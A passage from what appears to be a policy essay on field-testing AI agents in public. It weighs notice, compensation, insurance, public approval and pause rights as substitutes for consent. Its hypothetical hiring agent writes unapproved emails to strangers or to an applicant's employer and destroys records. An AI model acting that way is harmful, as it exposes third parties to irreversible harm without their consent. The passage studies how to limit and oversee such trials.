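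The company could make rejections reversible by keeping each job open until a recruiter has reviewed every rejection, though this would slow hiring. It can't undo an email that tells an applicant's current boss she is looking for work. The law also doesn't clearly cover such an email. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "content" among the possible outputs, but the reversal rule covers only predictions, recommendations and decisions. A developer could argue that an email is content and so exempt, and an authority could reply that sending it was a decision.

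Getting consent is even harder when the recipient isn't known in advance. If the agent looks up a referee called J. Martin and writes to the wrong one, nobody could have asked that person beforehand. The mail system could block every address that a recruiter has not approved, but then the trial can't show how often an agent with free access to email would write to a stranger. The developer would have to study that with a simulated mail system and accept the limits on what it can learn from simulation, as described in the first premise of the consent argument.

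### Substitutes for consent

**Notice** is the easiest substitute for consent. In the EU, people who deal directly with an AI system must generally be told so, under transparency rules that have applied since August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The box supplier's clerk would then know that she is writing to a machine, but not that the machine is on trial. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) call for a stronger form of informed consent that alerts people that they are subjects of an experiment. Notice comes close to consent when it gives people a way to opt out, which a sign on a test car does not give a pedestrian. The agent's emails could do so by stating that it is on trial and that anyone who replies with the word "person" will reach an employee.

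**Compensation** suits losses that money can repair, such as the supplier's cardboard, but does little for the family of someone who has died. Article 60 makes the developer liable for damage, but only under existing liability law, so a victim may still have to prove fault or trace the harm to the agent. A promise to pay for any loss the trial causes, regardless of fault, would be a better substitute.

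**Insurance** ensures that there is money to compensate people who are harmed. California requires $5 million in financial cover before a road test, but Article 60 has no such requirement. Insurance could also discourage reckless trials, because developers would pay for the risk in advance. Take the earlier example of an agent that destroys $10 million worth of records once in a million tasks. An insurer who knew that rate would charge at least $3 million to cover a trial of 300,000 tasks. In practice the insurer would not know the rate, because the trial is meant to help measure it.

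**Public approval** is the most plausible substitute for individual consent when the risk falls on everyone in a place, as it does on a city's streets. Van de Poel relies on it, but he warns that a majority may impose unfair sacrifices on a few, so he adds the conditions on fairness and withdrawal. Fortune's *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) proposed legally required review boards at self-driving companies, with members from the public, government, law and ethics. Such a board could judge a trial in more detail than a legislature can, although one attached to a company would need protection from that company. Approval also has to come from people who represent those at risk. Utah's AI office approved the prescription trial, but the physicians on the medical board heard about it only after it had begun.

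**A right to stop the trial** is useful only if its holder can notice the danger in time. An applicant who withdraws under Article 60 stops the agent's work only on their own file and does not undo what it has already done. A referee who receives 30 identical emails in an hour may be the first to see that something is wrong, but has no right to stop the agent. The developer could give every recipient a contact who can pause the agent at once and must explain any decision to restart it. Competitors and pranksters might abuse a button that stopped the agent automatically, so a person should review each complaint, within minutes if the agent is still sending emails.
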